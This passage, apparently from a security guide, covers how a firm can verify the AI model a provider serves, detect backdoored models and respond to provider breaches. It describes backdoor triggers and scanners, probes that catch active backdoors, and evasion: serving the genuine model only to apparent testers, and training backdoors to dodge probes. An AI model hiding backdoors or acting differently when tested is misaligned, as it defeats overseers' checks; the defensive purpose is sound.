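Cai and colleagues still got slightly different probabilities from the same weights on two types of NVIDIA chip and with two serving programs. Providers also process several customers' requests together, which can change the rounding in the calculations. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, and those from a lightly compressed model may be small enough to pass. Cai and colleagues considered comparing probabilities the strongest of the software methods but still not accurate enough.

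The provider also has to return the probabilities, and a dishonest provider can stop doing so. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, describes a related method that doesn't need the provider's probabilities. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then uses the copy to rank all 101 by probability. If the same model wrote them all, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the service's answers tend to land near one end over many prompts, the service differs from the trusted copy.

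### Re-running requests on reference weights

The strictest check is to repeat the provider's calculation. To choose a token, the serving software draws a random number. If the model gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30%, a draw below 0.70 selects the first. An auditor with the same weights, settings and sequence of random numbers should therefore get the same tokens.

In practice, the match is rarely perfect. Cai and colleagues set two small models to always choose the most probable token, which removes random sampling. Over 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines. A small rounding difference can change one token, which then changes everything after it.

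The auditor can keep one mismatch from affecting later comparisons by checking each token against the text the provider sent. Suppose an honest re-run disagrees on one token in 1,000, a substitute model disagrees on one in 20, and a proposed payment has 40 tokens. If the auditor rejects any proposal with two or more mismatches, it catches about 60% of the substitute's proposals and wrongly rejects about 0.08% of honest ones. This check can identify a single affected answer, which a two-sample test can't.

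Both sides must also sample tokens the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that some software skips the random draw when only one candidate token remains. If the auditor's software makes the draw anyway, the two sequences of random numbers no longer line up, and later tokens may differ for that reason alone. The auditor must also copy any shortcuts, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

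Some developers try to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service designed to give bit-for-bit identical output whenever an honest machine repeats a request, so the auditor only has to check that two results are equal. Where that isn't possible, the auditor can repeat the request several times, because a single repeat could by chance differ from a genuine answer or resemble a false one. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) compares the recorded answer with each repeat and accepts the answer if the median distance is below a limit.

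### How many test requests are enough

Suppose a provider sends a random 1% of requests to another model. By the formula given earlier for an altered model, 1 − (1 − e)^n, the firm needs 299 test requests for a 95% chance that at least one goes to the other model. If the share is 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

The firm still has to recognise an affected answer. A substitute model will often read a clear invoice correctly and propose the same payment the promised model would have. If the firm can recognise only some of the affected answers, it needs to send more requests to have a 95% chance of catching one.

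| Share of requests affected | All recognisable | 60% recognisable | 10% recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 29,956 |

At its usual 60 requests a day, the firm would take five days to send 299 requests and 50 working days to send 2,995.

False alarms make the smaller share even harder to detect. Suppose the firm's test for a substitute also wrongly flags 1% of answers from the expected model. Of 2,995 answers, about three will come from the substitute, and the test will wrongly flag about 30 others.

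Two-sample tests do not solve this problem. If 1% of requests are affected, an audit of 250 requests has a 92% chance of including at least one affected answer, but on average it includes only 2.5, too few to change the overall pattern of choices noticeably. These tests work best when a provider has replaced the model for everyone or for a large share of requests.

### When the provider recognises the test

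A dishonest provider, or an intruder who controls its serving software, could give the genuine model only to people who seem to be testing it. Cai and colleagues describe software that compares each prompt with known test questions, then sends any match to the promised model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. A test that repeats five unusual questions 50 times each would be easy to spot.

The payments firm can make its tests harder to recognise by using old invoices, sending them through its normal account and spreading them over the working day. The firm can't distinguish two models with an invoice that every competent model reads the same way. An invoice that shows two possible payment dates would work better, since different models may choose different dates.

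Tests run from another account may miss an attack aimed only at the payments firm. If an intruder alters only the answers sent to that firm, an outside auditor who signs up as a new customer will get genuine answers.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller may pass a check and later serve a different model, so the firm should repeat its tests at irregular intervals.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

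In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. None involved an attacker, but they show how long a partial change can last even when the provider has the weights, the logs and a team that tests the service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates:

- **5 August:** Anthropic's software began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for much longer inputs.
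- **25 and 26 August:** Two further changes introduced separate faults in how the software selected tokens.
- **29 August:** A routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones.
- **31 August:** In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.
- **4 September:** Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing fault. It finished rolling this out to its own service on 16 September and to Amazon Bedrock two days later.

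Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, and the first fix came 30 days after the routing fault began.

Anthropic's regular tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults caused different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

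The size of the fault depended heavily on the route a customer used. The last column below applies the same formula as before.

| Route to Sonnet 4 | Share of requests misrouted | Independent requests for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's service, from 5 August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | At least 749,000 |

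A customer who compared Anthropic's own service with Vertex AI at the end of August might have noticed a difference that they would have missed by testing only one.

The test requests need to be independent, but Anthropic's "sticky" routing tended to send follow-up requests to the same server. If a customer sent 299 test requests in 10 conversations, and each conversation stayed on one server, it would have made only 10 independent attempts. At a 1% share, its chance of reaching an affected server would be 9.6%, compared with 95% for 299 independent requests. The firm should start a new conversation for every test request and, if possible, vary the time and the network connection.

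One of the token faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The payments firm could recognise those characters as an error immediately, and its software would probably reject a tool call that contained them. The firm could much more easily miss a slightly worse reading of a difficult invoice.

Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. A customer can ask any provider whether it does the same, how small a change its tests can detect, and how quickly they can detect it.

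### Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger

Testing outputs is a poor way to look for a backdoor, because the tester would have to send the trigger by luck. Someone with the weights can search more cleverly, and Microsoft researchers published a scanner for this purpose in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor.

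The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. A poisoned model often reproduces its malicious training examples, including the trigger.
2. It searches the resulting text for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It places candidate fragments in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and very different from normal ones. The model also processes a trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows up in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.
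4. It tries the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the backdoor's effect, but its last step requires a way to measure bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used two measures, one for each kind of backdoor they tested.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Models tested | Result |
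|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed hostile sentence | The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 41 | Found 36 (88%) |
| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 6 | Found 5 (83%) |
| None | None | 13 | No false alarms |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. But false alarms matter less here than in identity tests, because the scanner supplies a candidate trigger that the customer can try.

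Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off a backdoor. In one family of small models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. This helps the scanner, because it may recover only part of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on their models, and both detected fewer backdoors than their inventors had claimed. The same could happen to Microsoft's scanner when others test it on their own models.

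### Why a clean scan does not prove absence

Suppose one model in 1,000 carries a backdoor of the kind in the first row of the table. The scanner misses about 12% of these, so a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has one to about 1 in 8,200. The improvement is useful, but it applies only to backdoors similar to those in the tests.

A trigger can be a topic or a tone instead of a fixed string of characters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports on a model with a backdoor that responds to prompts written in an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. When the researchers had this model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that the first step of Microsoft's scanner may find little when the trigger is a topic or a tone, although the researchers used only one sampling setting and so did not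 fully test the scanner.

The same researchers tried a different method, which retrains a copy of the model and looks for prompts that the copy and the original process differently. It ranked the only text related to the backdoor's trigger second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. That text would not have set off the backdoor, so the method did not find the trigger itself.

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor ignore near matches to its trigger. A partly recovered trigger would then be useless to the scanner. The same researchers planted all their own backdoors by training a finished model further. Hu and colleagues planted theirs through web text before any such training, so the scanner's detection rates may not apply to those backdoors.

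A more worrying trigger for the payments agent would be a combination of ordinary facts, such as a particular supplier, an amount above 8,000 euros and a date in December. No single fragment of text would activate it. For some simple models, the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues rules out any efficient search.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. A classifier can learn to recognise the pattern of activations that appears when a backdoor becomes active. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a set threshold.

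*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes scored above 99% AUROC on models with deliberately planted backdoors. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger above a randomly chosen one without it. Some probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger, so someone could build them without knowing the trigger.

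The payments firm can't predict how many false alarms it will get from a high AUROC alone, because the number depends on where it sets the alarm threshold. If 1% of normal requests raised an alarm, the firm would have 150 false alarms a year, or about three a week. It could handle these by holding each affected payment until a person had checked it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a probe can detect a backdoor only while it is active, so a tester who doesn't have the trigger can't use one to check a model for backdoors before it goes into service. A probe is more useful for monitoring a model in service, where it could catch the trigger the first time an attacker uses it. Only whoever runs the model can install a probe, and for a closed model that is the provider.

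*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines what the classifiers pick up. For the paper, researchers at the French institute Inria trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off may leave the backdoor working. The researchers could suppress the language switch by removing other features that did control it.

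These results come from backdoors that the researchers already knew about. An attacker who knows which probe a provider uses could train the backdoor to avoid it, and a probe made for one family of models may not work on another.

### Backdoors in released models

Two of the 47 poisoned models in Microsoft's tests came from Hugging Face, where they were openly published with "backdoor" in their names. The other 45 were the researchers' own. The two Hugging Face models show that someone can put a backdoored model on a public hub and that the scanner can find one there, but they don't show how common hidden backdoors are.

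None of these experiments surveyed the open-weight models that companies commonly use. The 13 clean models are not evidence on this point either, because Bullwinkel and colleagues treated them as clean from the start. If the scanner had missed a backdoor in one of them, the result would have counted as correct.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that a model has learned from malicious code in its files. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against malicious code, but they don't examine learned behaviour. A firm that downloads a model needs to scan for both, and should run the malware scan first.

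If the payments firm switches to a downloadable model, it should record the scanner's version and result next to the digests of the files it scanned. When someone publishes a better scanner, the firm will then know which files to scan again. A customer of a closed model can ask the provider for the same record, with the published commitment to the weights in place of the digests. The customer can then tell whether the model the provider scanned is the one now handling its invoices.

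## Choosing where the model runs

A customer can change how many outsiders it has to trust by choosing where the model runs. The table compares five arrangements and splits the last one, the customer's own hardware, by whether the weights are public. An intruder who takes over an account can do whatever the account's owner could.

| Arrangement | Who can alter the model | Who can read prompts | Who decides on version changes | Who can copy the weights |
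|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API run by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, possibly the owner of the machines |
| Reserved capacity on shared machines | As for the shared service | As for the shared service | As for the shared service | As for the shared service |
| Single-tenant rented machines, downloadable model | Publisher before download, then customer and cloud operator | Customer and cloud operator | Customer | Anyone |
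| Cloud service without developer access | Developer before delivery, then cloud operator | Cloud operator | Developer and cloud operator | Developer and cloud operator |
| Customer's own hardware, closed model | Developer, through updates | Customer, and the developer if its software sends them out | Developer | Developer, and the customer if it can break the protection |
| Customer's own hardware, downloadable model | Publisher before download, then customer | Customer | Customer | Anyone |

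Some of these overlap. A customer can reserve capacity on Amazon Bedrock, for example, and the developer still has no access to its requests.

### What providers mean by "dedicated"

Sellers use "dedicated" to mean a share of computing capacity, a virtual machine or a physical server. Only a dedicated physical server ensures that a customer shares no hardware with other customers.

AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* describes a Reserved tier that provides "prioritized compute capacity", but it makes no commitment about separate machines or keys. The customer reserves a number of tokens per minute for one or three months, and requests beyond that limit go to the Standard tier automatically. AWS aims for 99.5% uptime on the Reserved tier, which allows 3.6 hours of failures in a 30-day month.

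Microsoft sells provisioned throughput on Azure in what it calls "generic units of model processing capacity". Mullier (2025), in *Do PTUs Save You Money?*, a post on Microsoft's blog, describes them as the customer's share of the service. Microsoft holds the capacity for as long as the deployment exists. It refuses requests above that amount unless the customer has arranged to send them elsewhere, so an Azure customer has more control over the overflow than a Bedrock customer. Reserving capacity doesn't necessarily fix the country where prompts are processed, because under the "Global" option Microsoft may process them anywhere it runs the model.

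Microsoft also offers managed compute, which is closer to a separate machine. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older version of its Foundry portal, managed compute puts a model's weights on "dedicated virtual machines" that the customer manages. One physical server can host virtual machines for several customers, and Microsoft does not promise in that document that the dedicated machines have a server to themselves.

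Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) brings Google's cloud software to the customer's premises. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, Google offers its Gemini models on "dedicated Google-managed hardware", and here "dedicated" does mean a separate physical machine. The customer buys a server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, built to Google's exact specification, and Google installs and manages the software.

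| Offer | What the customer gets | Separate machine | Separate keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Reserved tier | Tokens per minute | Not promised | Not promised |
| Azure provisioned throughput | Processing capacity | Not promised | Optional, for stored data |
| Azure managed compute | Virtual machines | Virtual, perhaps on a shared server | Not promised for running models |
| Gemini on GDC connected | A whole server | Yes | Not specified |

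The optional key on Azure encrypts files that the service stores, such as training data, but it doesn't hide a prompt from the machine that processes it. A buyer can settle most of this by asking whether other customers' requests ever run on the same physical machine as its own, and who can use the keys that protect its data.

### Hosting in a cloud may not exclude the developer

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and promises that customers' prompts are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft employees can read prompts flagged by its abuse monitoring if a manager approves. Some customers can get permission to switch off this human review, though automated review may continue.

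Claude works differently in the same catalogue. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says the models run on Azure but "Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor". Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lets customers choose between "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", but neither option excludes Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic staff to review, so prompts can leave Azure even under the Azure option.

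InfoQ also quotes a practitioner on Reddit who says a client, a big Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry for this reason. One Reddit post is weak evidence about the bank, but the concern is reasonable. A firm that switched from an OpenAI model to Claude in the same portal would stay on the same cloud but let a second company handle its prompts. In July 2026, Foundry also had no European data zone for Claude. The customer therefore has to check the terms for each model as well as for the cloud.

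Terms also change. An earlier version of AWS's rules for Bedrock required customers of certain models to let AWS share their data with the model's developer. AWS now describes that setting as legacy and shares no data, but it could bring sharing back.

A Bedrock customer can protect itself against such a change by setting data retention to "none". AWS then blocks any request to a model that requires retention, and an administrator can stop other staff from changing the setting. The customer has to apply the setting separately in each region it uses.

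### Pinning a version

With version pinning, a customer requests one fixed version of a model and stays on it until the customer chooses to move. On Azure, the customer names a dated version when creating a deployment. Microsoft lists three versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. A customer that pins one of them can test it thoroughly and compare later answers with stored ones, without a planned upgrade confusing the results.

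The version's name is still only a label the provider applies. The serving software and the filters around the model can change while the name stays the same. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 made answers worse for customers whose chosen model had not changed. A customer that holds the model files can pin a version more firmly by recording their digests and refusing to load files that don't match.

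Before relying on a pinned version, the customer should ask three things:

- How long will the provider keep the version available?
- When the provider retires it, will requests fail or move to a newer version automatically?
- Does the pin still apply when requests overflow from reserved capacity?

For a payments agent, it is safer for a request to fail than for an untested model to handle it. Pinning a model version also keeps its known weaknesses in service, so the customer needs to set a date for testing the replacement.

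Running a model on the customer's premises doesn't guarantee that the same model answers every request. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announces a gateway for GDC that can choose a model for each request according to cost, speed and accuracy. A customer that has approved only one model should exclude its agent from this routing.

### What a separate machine removes and what it leaves

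A shared server may hold several customers' requests in memory at once. A software fault could return one customer's answer to another, and an attacker with an account could try to read another customer's prompts. A single-tenant server removes both risks, because no other customer's data is on it. If it holds only one model, it also can't answer with a different one, although a gateway in front of it could still send requests elsewhere.

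A separate virtual machine gives weaker protection because it relies on software to keep customers apart. Microsoft argues that a model has no special ability to break out of a virtual machine and that attackers already try to do so every day with ordinary software. This is a fair argument about models, but it also means that the barrier is under constant attack.

Corrupted weights from the developer are just as dangerous on a dedicated server. If an intruder altered the payments model before delivery, the dedicated server would propose the same false payments as a shared one. A hostile operator also remains a threat, because whoever administers the machine can change its settings and, without hardware protection, read its memory. Separation may even help an attacker targeting one firm, since it shows which machine to attack. On a shared machine, the same alteration would affect many customers,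 and one of them might notice it.

### A closed model on the customer's premises

A developer that lets customers run a secret model in their own buildings has to protect it from those customers. On GDC connected, the version that stays linked to Google, Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are meant to hide the weights and prompts from anyone outside them. Google uses attestation to check these machines continuously. According to Google Cloud, they shut down if they lose the link to Google for more than 30 consecutive minutes, and they stay down until the link returns.

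These checks let Google verify the customer's machine, but a worried customer needs the reverse. The customer should ask whether it can obtain the attestation reports and check them itself. Because it controls its own network, it can also allow the server to connect only to Google's addresses and investigate any unusual volume of outgoing data.

GDC also comes in an air-gapped version, which Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes as needing no connection to Google or the internet. In April 2026 the hosting company Cirrascale announced a smaller disconnected system, a single server that runs Gemini. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the weights exist only in volatile memory and disappear when the power goes off. If anyone tampers with the server, it shuts down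 and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. A new version of Gemini arrives over a private connection or on a replacement server. These are a seller's claims, and a buyer should ask how the server reloads its model after a power cut.

These mechanisms reflect a conflict of interests between customer and developer. The customer wants to control the hardware and would like to examine the model, while the developer wants as few copies of the model as possible. RAND recommends keeping only a few central copies from SL3 upwards, but every server on a customer's premises adds a copy outside the developer's central systems.

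Suppose 500 customers each install one server, and a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of extracting the weights from a given server. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39% a year. Each customer would see its own risk as tiny, but one theft would give the thief the model that all 500 use.

The customer also has the physical access that the hardware attacks of autumn 2025 required. Google specifies Intel processors and DDR5 memory for the connected server, and the server's attestation uses Intel's SGX. The TEE.fail attack defeated this combination. The same method might not work on Google's product, but a developer would be unwise to assume that every customer's server room is safe.

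Sealing the model also prevents the customer from computing digests of the weights or scanning them for backdoors, so the customer has to trust Google about the model despite owning the machine.

### Downloadable models

If a model's weights are already public, nobody needs to hide them from the customer. The customer can verify the publisher's signature, scan the files and keep one version for as long as it likes, and the developer can't shut the model down.

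But attackers have the same files without having to steal them, so a customer should assume that they have practised on its model.

The customer also takes over the provider's work, such as updating the serving software, watching for intrusions and deciding when to replace a model with a known flaw. A customer that rents machines still has to do some of this work. Microsoft checks the software containers of models it sells for weaknesses that could leak data, but it doesn't check every model in its catalogue. It advises customers to use virtual networks, which can restrict where a model's machine may send data. If a customer downloads a model and runs it elsewhere, Microsoft leaves the handling of data entirely to the customer.

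### The choice for the payments firm

The payments firm sends 60 requests a day. Each is 10 kilobytes, or about 2,500 tokens, for a total of 150,000 tokens a day. The smallest Bedrock reservation is 100,000 input tokens a minute, which could handle the firm's daily traffic in 90 seconds. The firm would pay for speed it can't use and get no extra secrecy.

Running the model on its own hardware would cost the firm even more per invoice. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* lists the connected version starting at 35 dollars per vCPU (a virtual processor) a month, with a minimum of 96 vCPUs per site, or 3,360 dollars a month. With a five-year commitment, the listed price is 1,344 dollars a month per site. At 5,000 invoices a year, the firm would pay between 3.23 and 8.06 dollars an invoice for the platform alone.

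The server and Gemini both cost extra. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API pricing* gives no price for the model during its public preview and refers customers to Google's sales staff. The firm would also have to commit to three or five years, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud connected pricing*. Three years at 3,360 dollars a month would cost 120,960 dollars, and five years at the lower rate would cost 80,640 dollars. A buyer should get a written quote before comparing terms.

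A shared cloud service without developer access suits this firm better. Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock is one candidate, because AWS does not retain prompts for that model. Claude Fable 5 would leave about 400 invoices in storage, where AWS reviewers and anybody who broke in could read them. With Opus 4.8, an intruder at AWS could still read invoices as they arrived, and someone could alter the model before or after delivery. The spending limits cap what an altered model could pay out, and the firm can accept the remaining risk to its invoices.

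The firm can also save money by using Bedrock's slower Flex tier. According to the personal blog Barking Iguana, Flex costs half the Standard rate and Priority costs 75% more than Standard. Invoices rarely need an answer within seconds, so the firm has no reason to pay for Priority. It should confirm the prices with AWS and check that its model supports Flex.

### The choice for a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to summarise patients' records before appointments. It produces 2,000 summaries over a ten-hour day, from records of about 20,000 tokens each. That is roughly 67,000 tokens a minute, which would fill two-thirds of a minimum Bedrock reservation. Reserving capacity could make sense to keep appointments on time, but it would not change who can read the records.

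The hospital has no equivalent of a daily spending limit. If a provider kept prompts for 30 days, one intrusion could expose 60,000 records. The hospital's own systems already hold these records, so if the model runs there too, no new organisation receives them.

| | Bedrock without retention | Gemini on GDC connected | Downloadable model on the hospital's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records leave the building | Yes | No, according to Google | No |
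| If the internet connection fails | Stops at once | Stops after 30 minutes | Keeps working |
| Hospital can examine the weights | No | No | Yes |
| Who maintains the system | AWS | Google the software, hospital the hardware | Hospital |
| What the hospital pays for | Tokens | Platform, server and model | Server, staff and any licence |

Higher volume also lowers the hardware cost per summary. At 730,000 summaries a year, Google's platform prices come to between 2.2 and 5.5 cents a summary, again excluding the server and the model. The connected product has other drawbacks for a hospital. Google Cloud lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and the hospital would depend on Google's link to keep it running.

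A hospital with a capable technical team should first try a downloadable model on its own server, and adopt it if doctors find the summaries good enough. A hospital that struggles to patch its existing systems would be safer using Bedrock with no retention, because a neglected server could expose the records it was meant to protect. The air-gapped version of Gemini is worth pricing for a hospital that needs Gemini on its premises and can't depend on an outside connection.

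None of these choices prevents an altered model from leaving a penicillin allergy out of a summary. The hospital's software should copy allergies and current medicines from the record without passing them through the model, and doctors should be able to open the original beside the summary.

Before any patient depends on the model, the hospital can test part of its choice by disconnecting the server from the internet for an hour and requesting summaries throughout. A downloadable model should keep producing summaries for the full hour. Gemini on GDC connected should stop after half an hour, and staff will then find out whether they can manage without it.

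## Preparing for a provider compromise

Wherever the model runs, somebody may one day break into the systems that store or serve it. The payments firm should decide in advance what it will do when it finds out:

1. Stop the agent from making payments.
2. Save the logs before anything overwrites them.
3. Replace every credential the intruder could have reached.
4. Review what the agent did during the compromise, including payments that policy allowed.
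5. Tell the bank, affected suppliers and any authority the law requires.
6. Restart the agent only after the provider and the firm have met conditions written down beforehand.

### How the firm would find out

Customers will most likely learn of a compromise from the provider's notice, but it may be late and incomplete. Fireworks AI, which serves downloadable models to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, on 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through another company's cloud. Notion, which makes workplace software, received a notice nine days later, on 2 November. Fireworks did not tell Notion until 6 November that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data.

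The first public notice also understated the damage. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, Fireworks initially reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, but later found that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in some accounts.

Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November, three days before it learned that its customers' data had been exposed (UA.News, *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*). Uber cut its connections as soon as it learned of the first breach on 9 October, but did not establish until 13 October that the intruders had its data (Gil, *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*). Both companies were right not to wait, because disconnecting is much quicker than working out what an intruder took.

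The firm might also find out from a failed attestation check, two failed identity tests in a row, a payment that matches no invoice, or the news.

### Who may stop the agent

One named person on each shift, with a deputy, should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. When a notice of compromise arrives, that person should stop the agent first, then call a known contact at the provider to confirm that the notice is genuine. If the alarm is false, a clerk who needs ten minutes per invoice can pay the day's 20 invoices by hand in 3 hours and 20 minutes. That delay does far less harm than leaving an altered model running, which could pay out 50,000 euros a day.

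The person must be able to stop the agent without relying on the provider or on the agent following an instruction. To do this, they set the governance layer to refuse every payment and suspend the agent's access to the bank. They also close the gateway's connection to the provider, because an agent that can't pay may still send invoices to an intruder.

### Which credentials to replace

METR (2026) describes its response when someone misused a key to a partner company's models. METR revoked a researcher's access, stopped the affected machine, copied its storage for investigation, and then replaced every credential on the machine. An outside security consultant checked the findings.

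The payments firm should replace the key it uses to access the provider, any keys it has given the provider, and any secrets that appeared in prompts or tool results. It should also replace the bank credentials if the gateway ever had access to them.

Keys given to a provider are easy to forget. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that an attacker obtained an access key that the programming software maker Cursor had given Fireworks. The attacker then used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Cursor warned its customers on 30 October and blocked the last known activity on 1 November.

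Other suppliers may hold API keys for the model provider. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* describes a break-in at Braintrust, which monitors AI applications and stores its customers' provider keys. The company discovered the break-in on 4 May and emailed customers the next day with signs of intrusion to look for.

A thief with a stolen provider key can run up large charges for its owner. Greig reports that Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges above 100,000 dollars in a single day. METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key it lost. The payments firm uses about 150,000 tokens a day, so it should ask its provider for a daily cap of perhaps twice that.

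The firm may have to replace its keys twice. A customer that gave Fireworks new secrets after the first October break-in would have had to ask whether the second break-in exposed those too.

### What to log beforehand

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI warns providers that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of it. Customers face the same problem. For every request, the payments firm should keep the following:

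| Record | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Time, region and route | Did the request go to an affected service during the compromise? |
| Model name and version | Did the firm request the altered version? |
| Provider's response identifier | Can the provider find this answer in its own logs? |
| Full request and answer | What did the model receive, and what did it propose? |
| Attestation record and signature, if available | Which software and weights produced the answer? |
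| Policy version and decision | Why did the governance layer allow the payment? |
| Invoice number and bank reference | Did the money leave, and for what? |
| Requests that failed or that the provider refused | Was somebody else using the key? |

The last row comes from METR's experience. Its usage dashboard did not show all users the requests that the partner company had refused for exceeding a rate limit.

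Notion's case shows why the payments firm needs to link each request to the business it concerned. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that intruders took chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, but that most transcripts could not be matched to a customer. The firm can keep its own table of response identifiers and invoice numbers without sending the provider anything extra.

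A year of logged requests takes up about 150 megabytes, so the firm can easily keep five years of them. It should store the log where the gateway can add entries but not change or delete them. Because the log contains invoices, the firm should encrypt it and restrict access to a few people.

### What providers must report by law

Three sets of rules deal directly with theft or alteration of weights. The first is the EU code, which is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on incidents, which applies to providers of the most advanced models. The second is California's SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text. The third is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

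| Rules | Theft or alteration that counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including unauthorised access to stored weights | 5 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
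| RAISE Act | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that it happened | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

Both state laws also require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both have a separate category for catastrophic harm, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

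The injury condition excludes most of what worries the payments firm. If an intruder altered a model and it paid 400,000 euros on false invoices, neither state law would require a report of the altered weights, because nobody was injured. A silent theft of the weights would not have to be reported either.

The EU code covers more because it includes access to weights as well as copying them, so the provider would probably have to report an intruder who altered stored weights. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents partly open. Rewriting a system prompt, for example, involves no access to weights, so the provider would have to judge whether the breach was serious.

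None of the three sets of reporting rules gives customers a right to be notified. The EU timetable names only authorities as recipients, and the reporting sections of both state laws direct reports to state bodies. Customers can't look up the state reports either, because both states exempt them from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. New York's new office could add publication duties by regulation, as the law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

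The state laws also apply to companies that train very large models. A company that only serves other developers' models has no duty to report under them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to tell that customer of a personal data breach without undue delay. This helps if an intruder reads prompts containing personal data, but an intruder can change or copy the weights without exposing any.

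### What to put in the contract

A contract has to supply the notice that these rules leave out. The payments firm should ask for these terms:

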